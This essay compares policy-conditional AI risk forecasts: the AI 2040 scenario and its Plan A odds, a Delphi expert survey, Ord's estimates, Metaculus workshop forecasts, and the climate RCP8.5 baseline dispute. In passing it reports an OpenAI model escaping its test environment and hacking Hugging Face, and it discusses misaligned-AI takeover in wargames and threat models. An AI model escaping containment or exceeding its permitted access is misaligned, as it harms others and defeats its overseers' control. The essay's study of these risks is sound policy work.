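The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed story of what would follow if governments adopted Plan A, the policy its authors recommend. In the story, Plan A delays the year in which companies build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040.

Hamamoto (2026) summarises the main steps in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029 an American president proposes that the United States and China stop racing, and China accepts. Both governments fear social upheaval and AI that nobody controls, and China also fears what America might do if it got superintelligence first. Neither trusts the other, so the deal relies on inspection. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Within a year, each is confident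 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. In the meantime, companies pause all new training but keep serving customers with existing models.

Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow it whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. Companies publish almost all their AI research but keep customers' conversations private. Dozens of companies in many countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. Finally, governments keep progress reversible by putting new data centres where a rival could easily seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapses, the owners would destroy their own chips to stop the other side taking them. AI matches top human experts in every field by 2035, and governments then hold it at that level while large numbers of these AIs work on making superintelligence safe.

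The length of the delay depends on forecasts of several trends. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why the authors didn't aim for a fifty-year delay. Arms control deals tend to break down, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might reach its own intelligence explosion in a little over a decade. Training also gets cheaper every year, so inspectors would eventually have to find small clusters of chips as well as giant data centres.

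Plan A also includes a lot of preparation. Even slowed AI makes the economy grow by about 50% in 2032, and few Americans still have paid jobs by the late 2030s, so the government shares the proceeds through a "citizen's dividend".

Plan A is presented as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it also predicts the effects of what it recommends. This makes it a policy-conditional forecast whose condition the forecasters want to make true. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow from them. He admits that the authors could have made that distinction clearer. For example, Plan A recommends a citizen's dividend with some foreign aid, but predicts that Americans would give foreigners much less than the authors would like. Readers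 can't tell from the payments in the story alone which part the authors endorse.

### The five plans and their odds

A supplement to *AI 2040* comes closer than the group's other forecasts to what a government would need, because it gives separate estimates for different policies. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, made the estimates of outcomes, which assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Hamamoto reports them together with the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan actually happening:

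| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down, with open research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | About 2 years (cyberattacks) or 3 (physical attacks) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
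| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at close to full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Halts frontier progress for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

Lifland has little confidence in his exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Other estimates differ. 80,000 Hours gives a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", which is a looser target. According to Frazier, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20% after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo also puts the risk of total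 catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, whereas Lifland's figures imply a 28% chance of takeover.

In the table, the chance of avoiding takeover depends on more than pace. Plans C and D differ by only about a month in length, yet Lifland gives C a 15-point better chance. Most of that difference must come from how the leading company uses the time. Going from C to B adds one or two years but only 10 more points. If figures this rough can support any conclusion, it is that safety work at a given pace matters a great deal, even to forecasters whose main proposal is to change the pace.

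The gap between Plans A and D is 47 points. Some of it may be a selection effect, since someone who imagines Plan A being attempted may also imagine unusually careful governments.

The estimates also depend on how strongly computing power affects the pace of AI progress. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further research, guesses that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo's offhand guess in the Lawfare interview was about three times as long, which is outside that interval. Larsen considers the size of this slowdown central to judging any policy that restricts chips.

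Slowing a trend can also create risks later. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls the chips that would accumulate under Plan A "dry tinder", because governments could use them to race if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo estimates that the race would go about ten times faster with a hundred times more computing power. This is why the plan makes new data centres easy to destroy. Larsen suggests a version that would mainly limit the number of chips instead of what researchers may do with them.

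### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes the case for presenting Plan A as a story. Scenario scrutiny means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which a policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is doing what best serves its own interests. A policy is probably flawed if nobody can write such a story, but this is a minimum test, and passing it isn't enough to justify adopting the policy.

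The group's example is a law that makes AI companies strictly liable for harm. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect the central choice in *AI 2027*, which is whether to keep using Agent-4 when a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability might still prevent other harms.

The test also changed the group's own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI fully automated coding. When they wrote this out, they realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, many of which didn't yet exist. They might never have noticed this problem if they had only proposed "a verified pause" in the abstract. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop these methods, which also changed what they thought governments should do first.

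The AI Futures Project acknowledges that readers and writers may overestimate how probable a detailed story is, and that writers can become more confident without noticing the parts they have glossed over. The group therefore recommends checking that a policy would work in many other plausible worlds. This is similar to RAND's advice to prepare for a range of futures. Larsen would like other people to write equally detailed scenarios for rival plans, including an indefinite halt, a limit on countries' stocks of chips, and a single international project to build advanced AI.

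Wargames expose the plan to some opposition, because players can try to break it. The group has run about 100 games, and in roughly ten of them the organisers told players at the start that America and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these games went much better on average. Imposing the agreement should avoid a selection effect. But ten games is a small sample, and the person playing the AI often decides whether it is aligned, which is one of the main things a policymaker would want to know.

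### The missing political will

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. This is probably the strongest objection to this method. Under the group's own rules, every government and company should follow its incentives. But in Plan A, America is wise "by narrative fiat", as Astral Codex Ten puts it, and only its rivals have to behave believably.

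Friedman argues that this hides the hardest part of the bargain. China might accept the deal to gain access to American research and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can detect cheating but can't make either side want to stay in the agreement. An American president would also need help from Congress, courts and private companies, which would be harder to get than the story suggests.

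Kokotajlo and his coauthors mainly reply that they never predicted adoption. Kokotajlo calls the scenario a vehicle for policy recommendations, and considers both a major deal with China and full research transparency unlikely. The group tried to choose measures it could at least imagine governments taking. Alexander adds that political change happens in crises, when governments turn to whatever plausible plan is ready. In an online exchange about scenario scrutiny, someone apparently replying for the AI Futures Project accepted that a plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally, if it comes with an argument that he probably will.

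This reply is good enough for estimating what a policy would do, since any such estimate has to assume that somebody adopts it. A plan with little chance of adoption may also still be worth promoting. By Lifland's figures, shifting 3 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk of takeover by about 1.4 points (0.03 × 47), which is a large benefit if the harm is human extinction.

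Plan A is less convincing about what happens after adoption. It needs American support from 2029 to 2040, through at least two presidential elections, and its recommendations can't determine who wins them. In one wargame, governments restricted computing power for several years without making research transparent, and learned little about how to make AI safe. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this kind of failure happening about twice. The story shows the plan surviving, but Friedman cites the authors' own estimate, given elsewhere, of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

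The scenario has little serious American regulation before the agreement with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks that regulating at home first would be more plausible and a better strategy. Friedman also favours starting small, with limited inspections and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader, but treats Plan A as at most a distant endpoint. They still disagree about whether there is time for a gradual approach. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated by about the end of 2028, and Friedman's approach could take much longer.

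### Trend forecasts that end in a call to slow down

Kokotajlo is the clearest exception to the idea that people who extrapolate trends recommend adapting to them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he bases his short timelines on METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. He estimates that automating the whole economy would bring in about $40 trillion a year, and that companies would have AGI well before they earned that much. OpenAI's revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, and at that rate it would reach $40 trillion by the early 2030s. He concludes that governments should interrupt the trend. The group's November update also extrapolated trends and then called for a pause.

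It is consistent to forecast where a trend will lead and also recommend changing it. A driver who learns that the car will reach a cliff in ten seconds at its present speed has a good reason to brake. A trend-conditional forecast favours preparation over changing the trend only if the reader can't change the trend, or doesn't think the outcome is bad enough to justify the drawbacks of intervening.

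The authors differ in how dangerous they think AI is and in how much they think their readers can do about it. Advice to prepare suits European and British officials, who can do little about the pace of American and Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project expects a race to end in extinction or dictatorship, and writes for Washington, which has much more power over that pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower changes that people can correct. These differences could produce the observed pattern of recommendations even if the choice between trend and policy conditions had no effect. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that two people who accept the same forecast can choose different actions because their values, options and tolerance for risk differ.

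The recommendations also overlap more than a choice between resilience and slowing down suggests. For the next year or two, Kokotajlo wants protection for whistleblowers, more transparency from companies and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor could support most of that without believing that superintelligence is near. They would disagree with Kokotajlo about limits on research or computing power, because the value of those limits depends heavily on whose forecast is right.

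### Whether the condition or the recommendation comes first

Some evidence suggests that the AI Futures Project decided what it wanted before it wrote the forecast. The essay on scenario scrutiny says that the authors wanted the pause in the story, and that the test changed how they got there. Hamamoto notes that Thomas Larsen, who started the project and had the final say on its content, had previously founded an organisation that campaigned for AI safety policy. The recommendation also stayed the same when the forecast changed substantially. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI rose to 2030 in late 2025 and had fallen back to about 2028 by the following August, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group had been writing for about a year, still favoured delay.

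Kokotajlo says he would lean towards Plan S if international deals could reliably last for decades, and towards something faster if it proved impossible to trust China for ten years. Both conditions concern how governments behave. This suggests that the authors' assumptions about government responses shape their choice between ways of slowing down more than the extrapolated trend does, though the trend is why they want to slow down at all.

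Forecasters may also choose a condition that suits the advice they want to give. Sarma and colleagues decline to say which policy options governments should pursue, and assuming the trend continues makes it easier to stay neutral. A month after publishing Plan A, the AI Futures Project began to assume development "as fast as is technically feasible". A critic could say this makes a slowdown look more necessary. The group's stated reason is that such forecasts are more informative, which is also plausible, and both could be true.

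The published documents can't establish whether a forecast's condition affected its recommendations, because they don't show what the same people would have recommended if they had started from a different condition. There are also few of them, and because several share authors, they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Early drafts would help show whether the condition or the recommendations came first. A better test would be to ask forecasters for their preferred policies, randomly assign each to write a trend-conditional or a policy-conditional forecast, and then ask again. If the two groups' recommendations differed more afterward than before, the condition would be at least part of the reason.

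## Expert estimates under different policy assumptions

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues came close to part of this test by asking AI experts how likely serious harm was under each of two policy assumptions. They didn't assign the assumptions at random or ask which policies the experts favoured, so their study can't show where recommendations come from. It does show how much the same expert's estimate changes when the policy assumption changes.

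### Three rounds and two scenarios

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

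For each of 24 risks, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" (existing practices, with no further measures aimed at AI risk) and again for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

| Level of harm | People | Money |
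|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The research group MIT FutureTech has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. Experts had to use the highest level that any of the ten reached. A financial crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe, so these estimates are not comparable with estimates of human extinction.

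### What changed with mitigations

Under business as usual, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none of the 24 fell below 5%. Of those five, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation and the combined category of inequality and unemployment were each at 11%.

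The table shows five risks for which the published results allow a comparison. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether a person misuses them or the AI does harm by itself. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. "Misalignment" means AI acting against the goals of its designers or users.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
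|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The estimates for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics each fell by about 10 percentage points, and the estimate for misalignment fell by 8. The estimates that started highest tended to fall furthest, and Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigations for them may already be under way, or the estimates may have had more room to fall. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

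Comparing proportional falls partly adjusts for the different starting points. By that measure, competitive dynamics looks the easiest of the five risks to reduce, though the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for its business-as-usual figure is 12% to 21.6%). But part of that fall may follow from the definitions, because the risk is that developers and states neglect safety in order to win, and the scenario assumes that organisations and governments make an effort on safety.

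The 18 risks are related, and some overlap by definition. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would therefore be wrong, though it would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The combined chance should be at least as high as the largest single one, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined estimate, and they warn against reading the results as a high probability that some catastrophe will happen.

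### What the experts had to fill in

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. The six experts who tested the survey took "pragmatic" to mean realistic near-term measures, but the researchers accept that the full panel may have imagined quite different policy packages.

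The experts' written comments suggest that they had different policies in mind. For toxic content, one expert imagined better default filters and stronger moderation by online platforms. For competitive dynamics, another suggested that developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and police each other through it. An expert on dangerous capabilities imagined controls on computing power and mandatory testing before release, which would be a much heavier intervention.

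Experts also had to choose a pace of AI progress for each scenario. One assumed that business as usual would include "continued capability scaling". Another, writing about misalignment, extrapolated from benchmarks and time horizons to predict that AI could reliably complete 40- to 80-hour tasks by 2030. The same expert thought much of the benefit of mitigations would come from slowing AI progress.

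The gap between that expert's two estimates is therefore close to Pearl's total effect, while an expert who assumed the same progress in both scenarios would have estimated only a direct effect. The published averages combine both kinds of estimate in unknown proportions. The assumptions about progress also became outdated quickly. The expert called 40 to 80 hours by 2030 a conservative forecast, but Todd's estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 40 hours in 2026, though at a 50% success rate.

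One expert asked whether to count all the harm that AI causes or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The expert gave the example of a statistical formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance might not cover, it is unclear how many of the deaths to blame on the formula.

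Every expert answered for both scenarios, so differences between people can't explain the gap between the two sets of estimates. But experts who estimate a risk both with and without mitigations can see which answer should be lower. Expected severity was lower with mitigations for all 24 risks, which could reflect a shared belief that mitigations work or just a shared understanding of which answer was expected. Giving each scenario to a different random half of the panel would have shown how much of the gap remained when experts saw only one scenario.

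The phrase "assuming business as usual" also leaves it unclear whether experts should give an observed or an interventional probability. The condition has arguably failed already, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted access to their cryptographic research, which looks like an additional measure. It is much less clear whether efforts so far amount to "pragmatic mitigations", so it may be impossible to score either set of estimates in 2030.

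### Who should act and who gets hurt

The experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how responsible each was for addressing a risk and how vulnerable it was to that risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Vulnerability was highest among AI users and people affected by AI decisions without using the AI themselves. This last group had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks, but median responsibility ratings of mostly 2 or 3.

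The experts rated suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data as the least vulnerable group and assigned them comparatively little responsibility, even though growth in AI capability depends on them. This suggests that the experts were thinking more about who designs and regulates AI than about who makes that growth possible.

Saeri and colleagues point out that the people most vulnerable to a risk are normally not the ones most responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers are the most vulnerable to crashes, while manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent them. Aviation has compulsory standards and liability to keep the responsible parties careful, but similar rules for AI are new or missing. A developer that slows down for safety also bears all of the resulting loss of business, while the benefit goes mostly to other people.

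Some experts disagreed about how much responsibility for AI harms should fall on users rather than developers. One argued that if the law held knife makers responsible for stabbings, they would end up selling blunt knives. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, arguing that platforms are the best place to intervene against false information even though individuals choose to share it. This is largely a disagreement about values, so more data wouldn't settle it.

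Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts to rate responsibility separately under each scenario, so the ratings can't show whether a policy condition changes whom experts hold responsible. They also asked for one overall rating of responsibility, so an expert might give a 5 both to a government that could prevent a harm and to a company that caused it.

### Ord's one in six and one in three

*The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. In an interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord says that this is "not a business as usual estimate", because it assumes that people will respond seriously as the dangers become clearer. If people mostly keep ignoring the dangers, Ord's estimate is about one in three. Ord compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, of which humanity will probably remove one and could, with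 enough effort, remove both.

These figures cover every existential risk, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Ord's estimate for AI alone is one in ten, and he gives no business-as-usual figure for it. Doubling it to one in five would assume that the expected response reduces AI risk by the same proportion as it reduces the other risks.

The response Ord expects halves his estimate of total risk, and pragmatic mitigations roughly halve several of the risks in the Delphi study. But this similarity is weak evidence that the two agree. Ord estimated the chance that humanity would permanently lose its potential within a century, while the Delphi experts estimated the chance of much smaller disasters within five years. Ord also assumed the policy response that seemed most likely, while the Delphi experts assumed one that might never happen.

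Ord preferred the all-things-considered figure partly because business as usual is "quite hard to define". It could mean that trends stay at the same level or that they continue on the same trajectory. If spending on AI safety has been doubling every year, it would stay constant under the first reading and grow 32-fold in five years under the second. Ord admitted that the preferred figure also has a problem, because it depends on whether people follow the advice in the book. At one point Ord even suggested that one in three might be the better headline figure, since it shows how much risk people could remove if they really tried.

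In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord thought that none of the book's main estimates had moved very far and that the news on AI was mixed. Ord also noted that an estimate might fall either because people had made the world safer or because they had discovered that the danger was never as great as they feared. If the Delphi study were repeated in a few years, lower figures could mean either. Comparing two scenarios at a single date avoids this ambiguity, because the experts have the same evidence for both.

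### Forecasts for named policies

Forecasters can avoid the vagueness of "pragmatic mitigations" by specifying the policy. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports their predictions.

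One policy would stop language models from calling themselves through programming interfaces. The worry was that AI agents might repeatedly improve their own "wrappers", the software that turns a language model into an agent. The median forecast for the chance of this happening was 90% without the policy, 67% with it, and 60% if the government also banned Americans from openly releasing models above a certain power.

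Participants gave the first policy only a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. Their figures imply an overall chance of self-improvement of 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% = 88.4%. This number alone doesn't show that the policy might reduce the chance by 23 points. An all-things-considered forecast gives very little information about the effect of a policy that the forecasters don't expect anyone to adopt.

Participants also gave American limits on computing power for AI training a 10% chance of adoption by 2025, but a 30% chance if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. ("Moderate" meant bad enough for a leader or senior minister of a major power to express concern publicly.) If AI laws tend to follow disasters, the 67% may understate how much the restriction helps, for the same reason that the emergency law in the earlier example seemed to cause catastrophes.

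Workshop participants also considered limits on computing power. They thought these would raise the chance of more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the top companies couldn't use their chips to pull ahead. More developers could mean a fiercer race, but the group that discussed this expected the benefit of slower progress to outweigh that harm.

These forecasts are a useful example of how to ask the question, but only five or six people answered each question on average, so one person could noticeably shift a median. Self-improving software is also not a harm in itself. Participants put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 2%, but Aldred gives no separate figures for that outcome under different policies.

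### How far wording moves an answer

Changes in wording unrelated to policy can move estimates as much as a change of policy does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This assumption is closer to a trend condition than to a policy condition, because it specifies that research continues but doesn't mention laws. Respondents had to decide whether a ban on large training runs would count as a disruption.

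Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of two versions of the question. One asked for the years by which the chance of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other asked for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first version put the 50% date 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Combining the two gave 2047. These dates are old now, but the 17-year gap between the versions is still informative because it is larger than the change since the previous survey. The combined date had moved by 13 years, in a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

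Grace and colleagues found a larger gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. The 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though occupations consist largely of tasks. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so some who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. But the occupations question also came after several questions about particular jobs, which may have affected the answers, so the gap can't be attributed to that assumption alone.

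The surveyed researchers also had trouble imagining a different past. Grace and colleagues asked them how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much of an input, such as funding or training data. A surprising number answered that progress would have been the same, or that there would have been none at all, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. This is a concern for surveys that ask experts to imagine a different future policy, which is usually harder to specify than half the funding.

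Changing how the question was asked had a far bigger effect in a survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) estimated long-term risks. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The follow-up differed in both the answer format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. Experts may be less suggestible, but the follow-up didn't include them.

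The format of the Delphi study could have had a similar influence in the other direction. An expert with no idea how bad a risk might be could divide 100 points equally among the five levels, giving catastrophe 20%, close to the highest average of 21.5%. The experts clearly distinguished between risks, so they weren't all doing this. Still, it is easy to give catastrophe 5 or 10 points and awkward to enter a one-in-a-million chance, which may partly explain why no risk fell below 5% even with mitigations.

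Summaries can also omit the conditions attached to an estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded AI development". The abstract mentions this condition but then omits it when giving the median answer, 70%, as the probability of existential risk from advanced AI. Attendees are unlikely to be typical of the public, and the 70% also applies to a narrower question than the summary suggests.

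### Whether differences are more reliable than levels

One objection is that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing actionable forecasts of existential risk. Forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right, and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

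In the persuasion tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The tournament's accuracy results so far don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts from all fields did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also treats as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

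A defender of these estimates could reply that a government choosing between policies mainly needs to know the difference in risk between them. If one person estimates the risk under both policies, that person's general optimism or pessimism affects both figures and may cancel out. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports Ord's warning that each figure for a particular risk could easily be three times too high or too low, which is more than the twofold gap between his totals of one in six and one in three. But if Ord has misjudged how dangerous the technology is, both totals are probably wrong in the same direction, and a serious response might still halve the risk.

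How much an error in the Delphi experts' estimates distorts the benefit of mitigations depends on the kind of error. If the experts overstated every risk threefold, the true risk from dangerous capabilities would be about 7.2% without mitigations and 4% with them. Mitigations would still cut the risk by 44%, but the reduction would be 3.2 points instead of 9.5. If the experts instead overstated every risk by 5 points, the true risk would be 16.5% without mitigations and 7% with them. The reduction would still be 9.5 points, but it would be 58% of the risk. Nobody knows which kind of error the experts made, so readers can't rely on both the 44% and the 9.5 points.

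Some errors don't cancel, because they affect only one scenario or affect the two differently. An expert who overestimates how well safety testing works will make the mitigated figure too low and leave the other unchanged. The same happens if the expert assumes slower AI progress in one scenario without saying so. Such assumptions can change estimates a lot. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk from AI when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. A difference between two policy scenarios is therefore more trustworthy when the forecaster names the policies and states the pace of progress in each. Neither the Delphi study nor Ord did this.

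If a government has reliable estimates that policy A would halve a risk and policy B would cut it by a tenth, it can conclude that A is more effective, however large the risk is. But to decide whether A is worth its cost, it also needs to know the size of the risk. The public put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% or at 1 in 30 million, depending on how the institute asked. With a world population of 8 billion, halving the first would save 80 million lives on average, and halving the second would save about 130.

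## How climate and budget forecasters chose their baselines

The benefit of a policy also depends on the baseline that people compare it with. Forecasters in climate science and American budgeting have argued publicly over which baseline to use. Both disputes lasted long enough for outsiders to see what each baseline contained and who preferred it.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

To project warming, climate modellers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Around 2010, researchers prepared four standard pathways for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They named each pathway after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, in watts per square metre, from RCP2.6, the lowest, to RCP8.5, the highest.

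According to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, energy modellers had planned to supply four emissions pathways together with a full account of population, economic growth and technology. But climate modellers needed their inputs by 2010, so the pathways were rushed out first, and the full accounts didn't appear until 2017. In the meantime, researchers had no consistent set of social assumptions behind the pathways.

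RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that assumed no climate policy. Its creators meant it as a very high case, at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. RCP6.0 could also be read as a medium no-policy baseline, but the model run behind it happened to include some climate policy. For anyone comparing action with inaction, the only pathway described as having no climate policy was therefore an extreme one.

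The original paper's wording made matters worse. Keywan Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one towards the top of the range of no-policy scenarios. Hundreds of later papers dropped "high-emission" and called it "business as usual". Riahi told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that modellers had not designed the published scenarios to be equally likely, so RCP8.5's place at the 90th percentile doesn't mean a 10% chance that the world will do worse. If several teams had published extra coal-heavy scenarios, RCP8.5's percentile would have fallen without any change in the world. Estimates of the actual chance varied widely. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures,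 and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that gave a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100.

Researchers also could not find the effect of climate policy by subtracting one pathway from another. The scientists who planned the pathways had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three, because its assumptions about society and technology differed from theirs. RCP8.5 combined very high population growth with slow technological progress. Attributing the gap between it and RCP2.6 to climate policy would have credited policy with the effects of a smaller population.

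### The argument over the label

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Coal was central to their argument. The highest emissions pathways required about 6.5 times as much coal use in 2100 as at the time they wrote, while International Energy Agency projections pointed to far lower emissions. According to Skeptical Science, a 2017 paper by Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already questioned whether the world had that much recoverable coal. In 2019, Hausfather and Ritchie proposed that "business as usual" now meant about 3°C of warming rather than 4°C or 5°C.

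The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive". That is fair as far as the physics goes, since a model's response to a given amount of carbon dioxide doesn't depend on the scenario's name. The change matters more for studies that used the label to tell readers where the world was heading.

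Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, went further and defended the pathway itself. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5, and that it was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies. According to Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, they also argued that coal use in 2090 matters less because most decisions about climate risk concern the next few decades, and that using a lower pathway for the previous 15 years would assume cuts in emissions "that did not occur".

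In a reply published later that year, the two critics argued that the match was close because RCP8.5 overestimated emissions from fossil fuels and underestimated emissions from clearing land, and the two errors cancelled. As an invented example, a pathway with 37 billion tonnes from fuel and 3 billion from land has the same total as a world that emits 35 billion from fuel and 5 billion from land. The match to mid-century therefore depended on land emissions continuing to rise, which the critics thought unlikely.

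The critics seem to have the stronger argument, partly because the test was easy. Emissions pathways start from the same place and separate slowly, so 15 years of agreement is weak evidence about the end of the century. The early grades for *AI 2027* have the same weakness, since they cover only the months before its two endings diverge.

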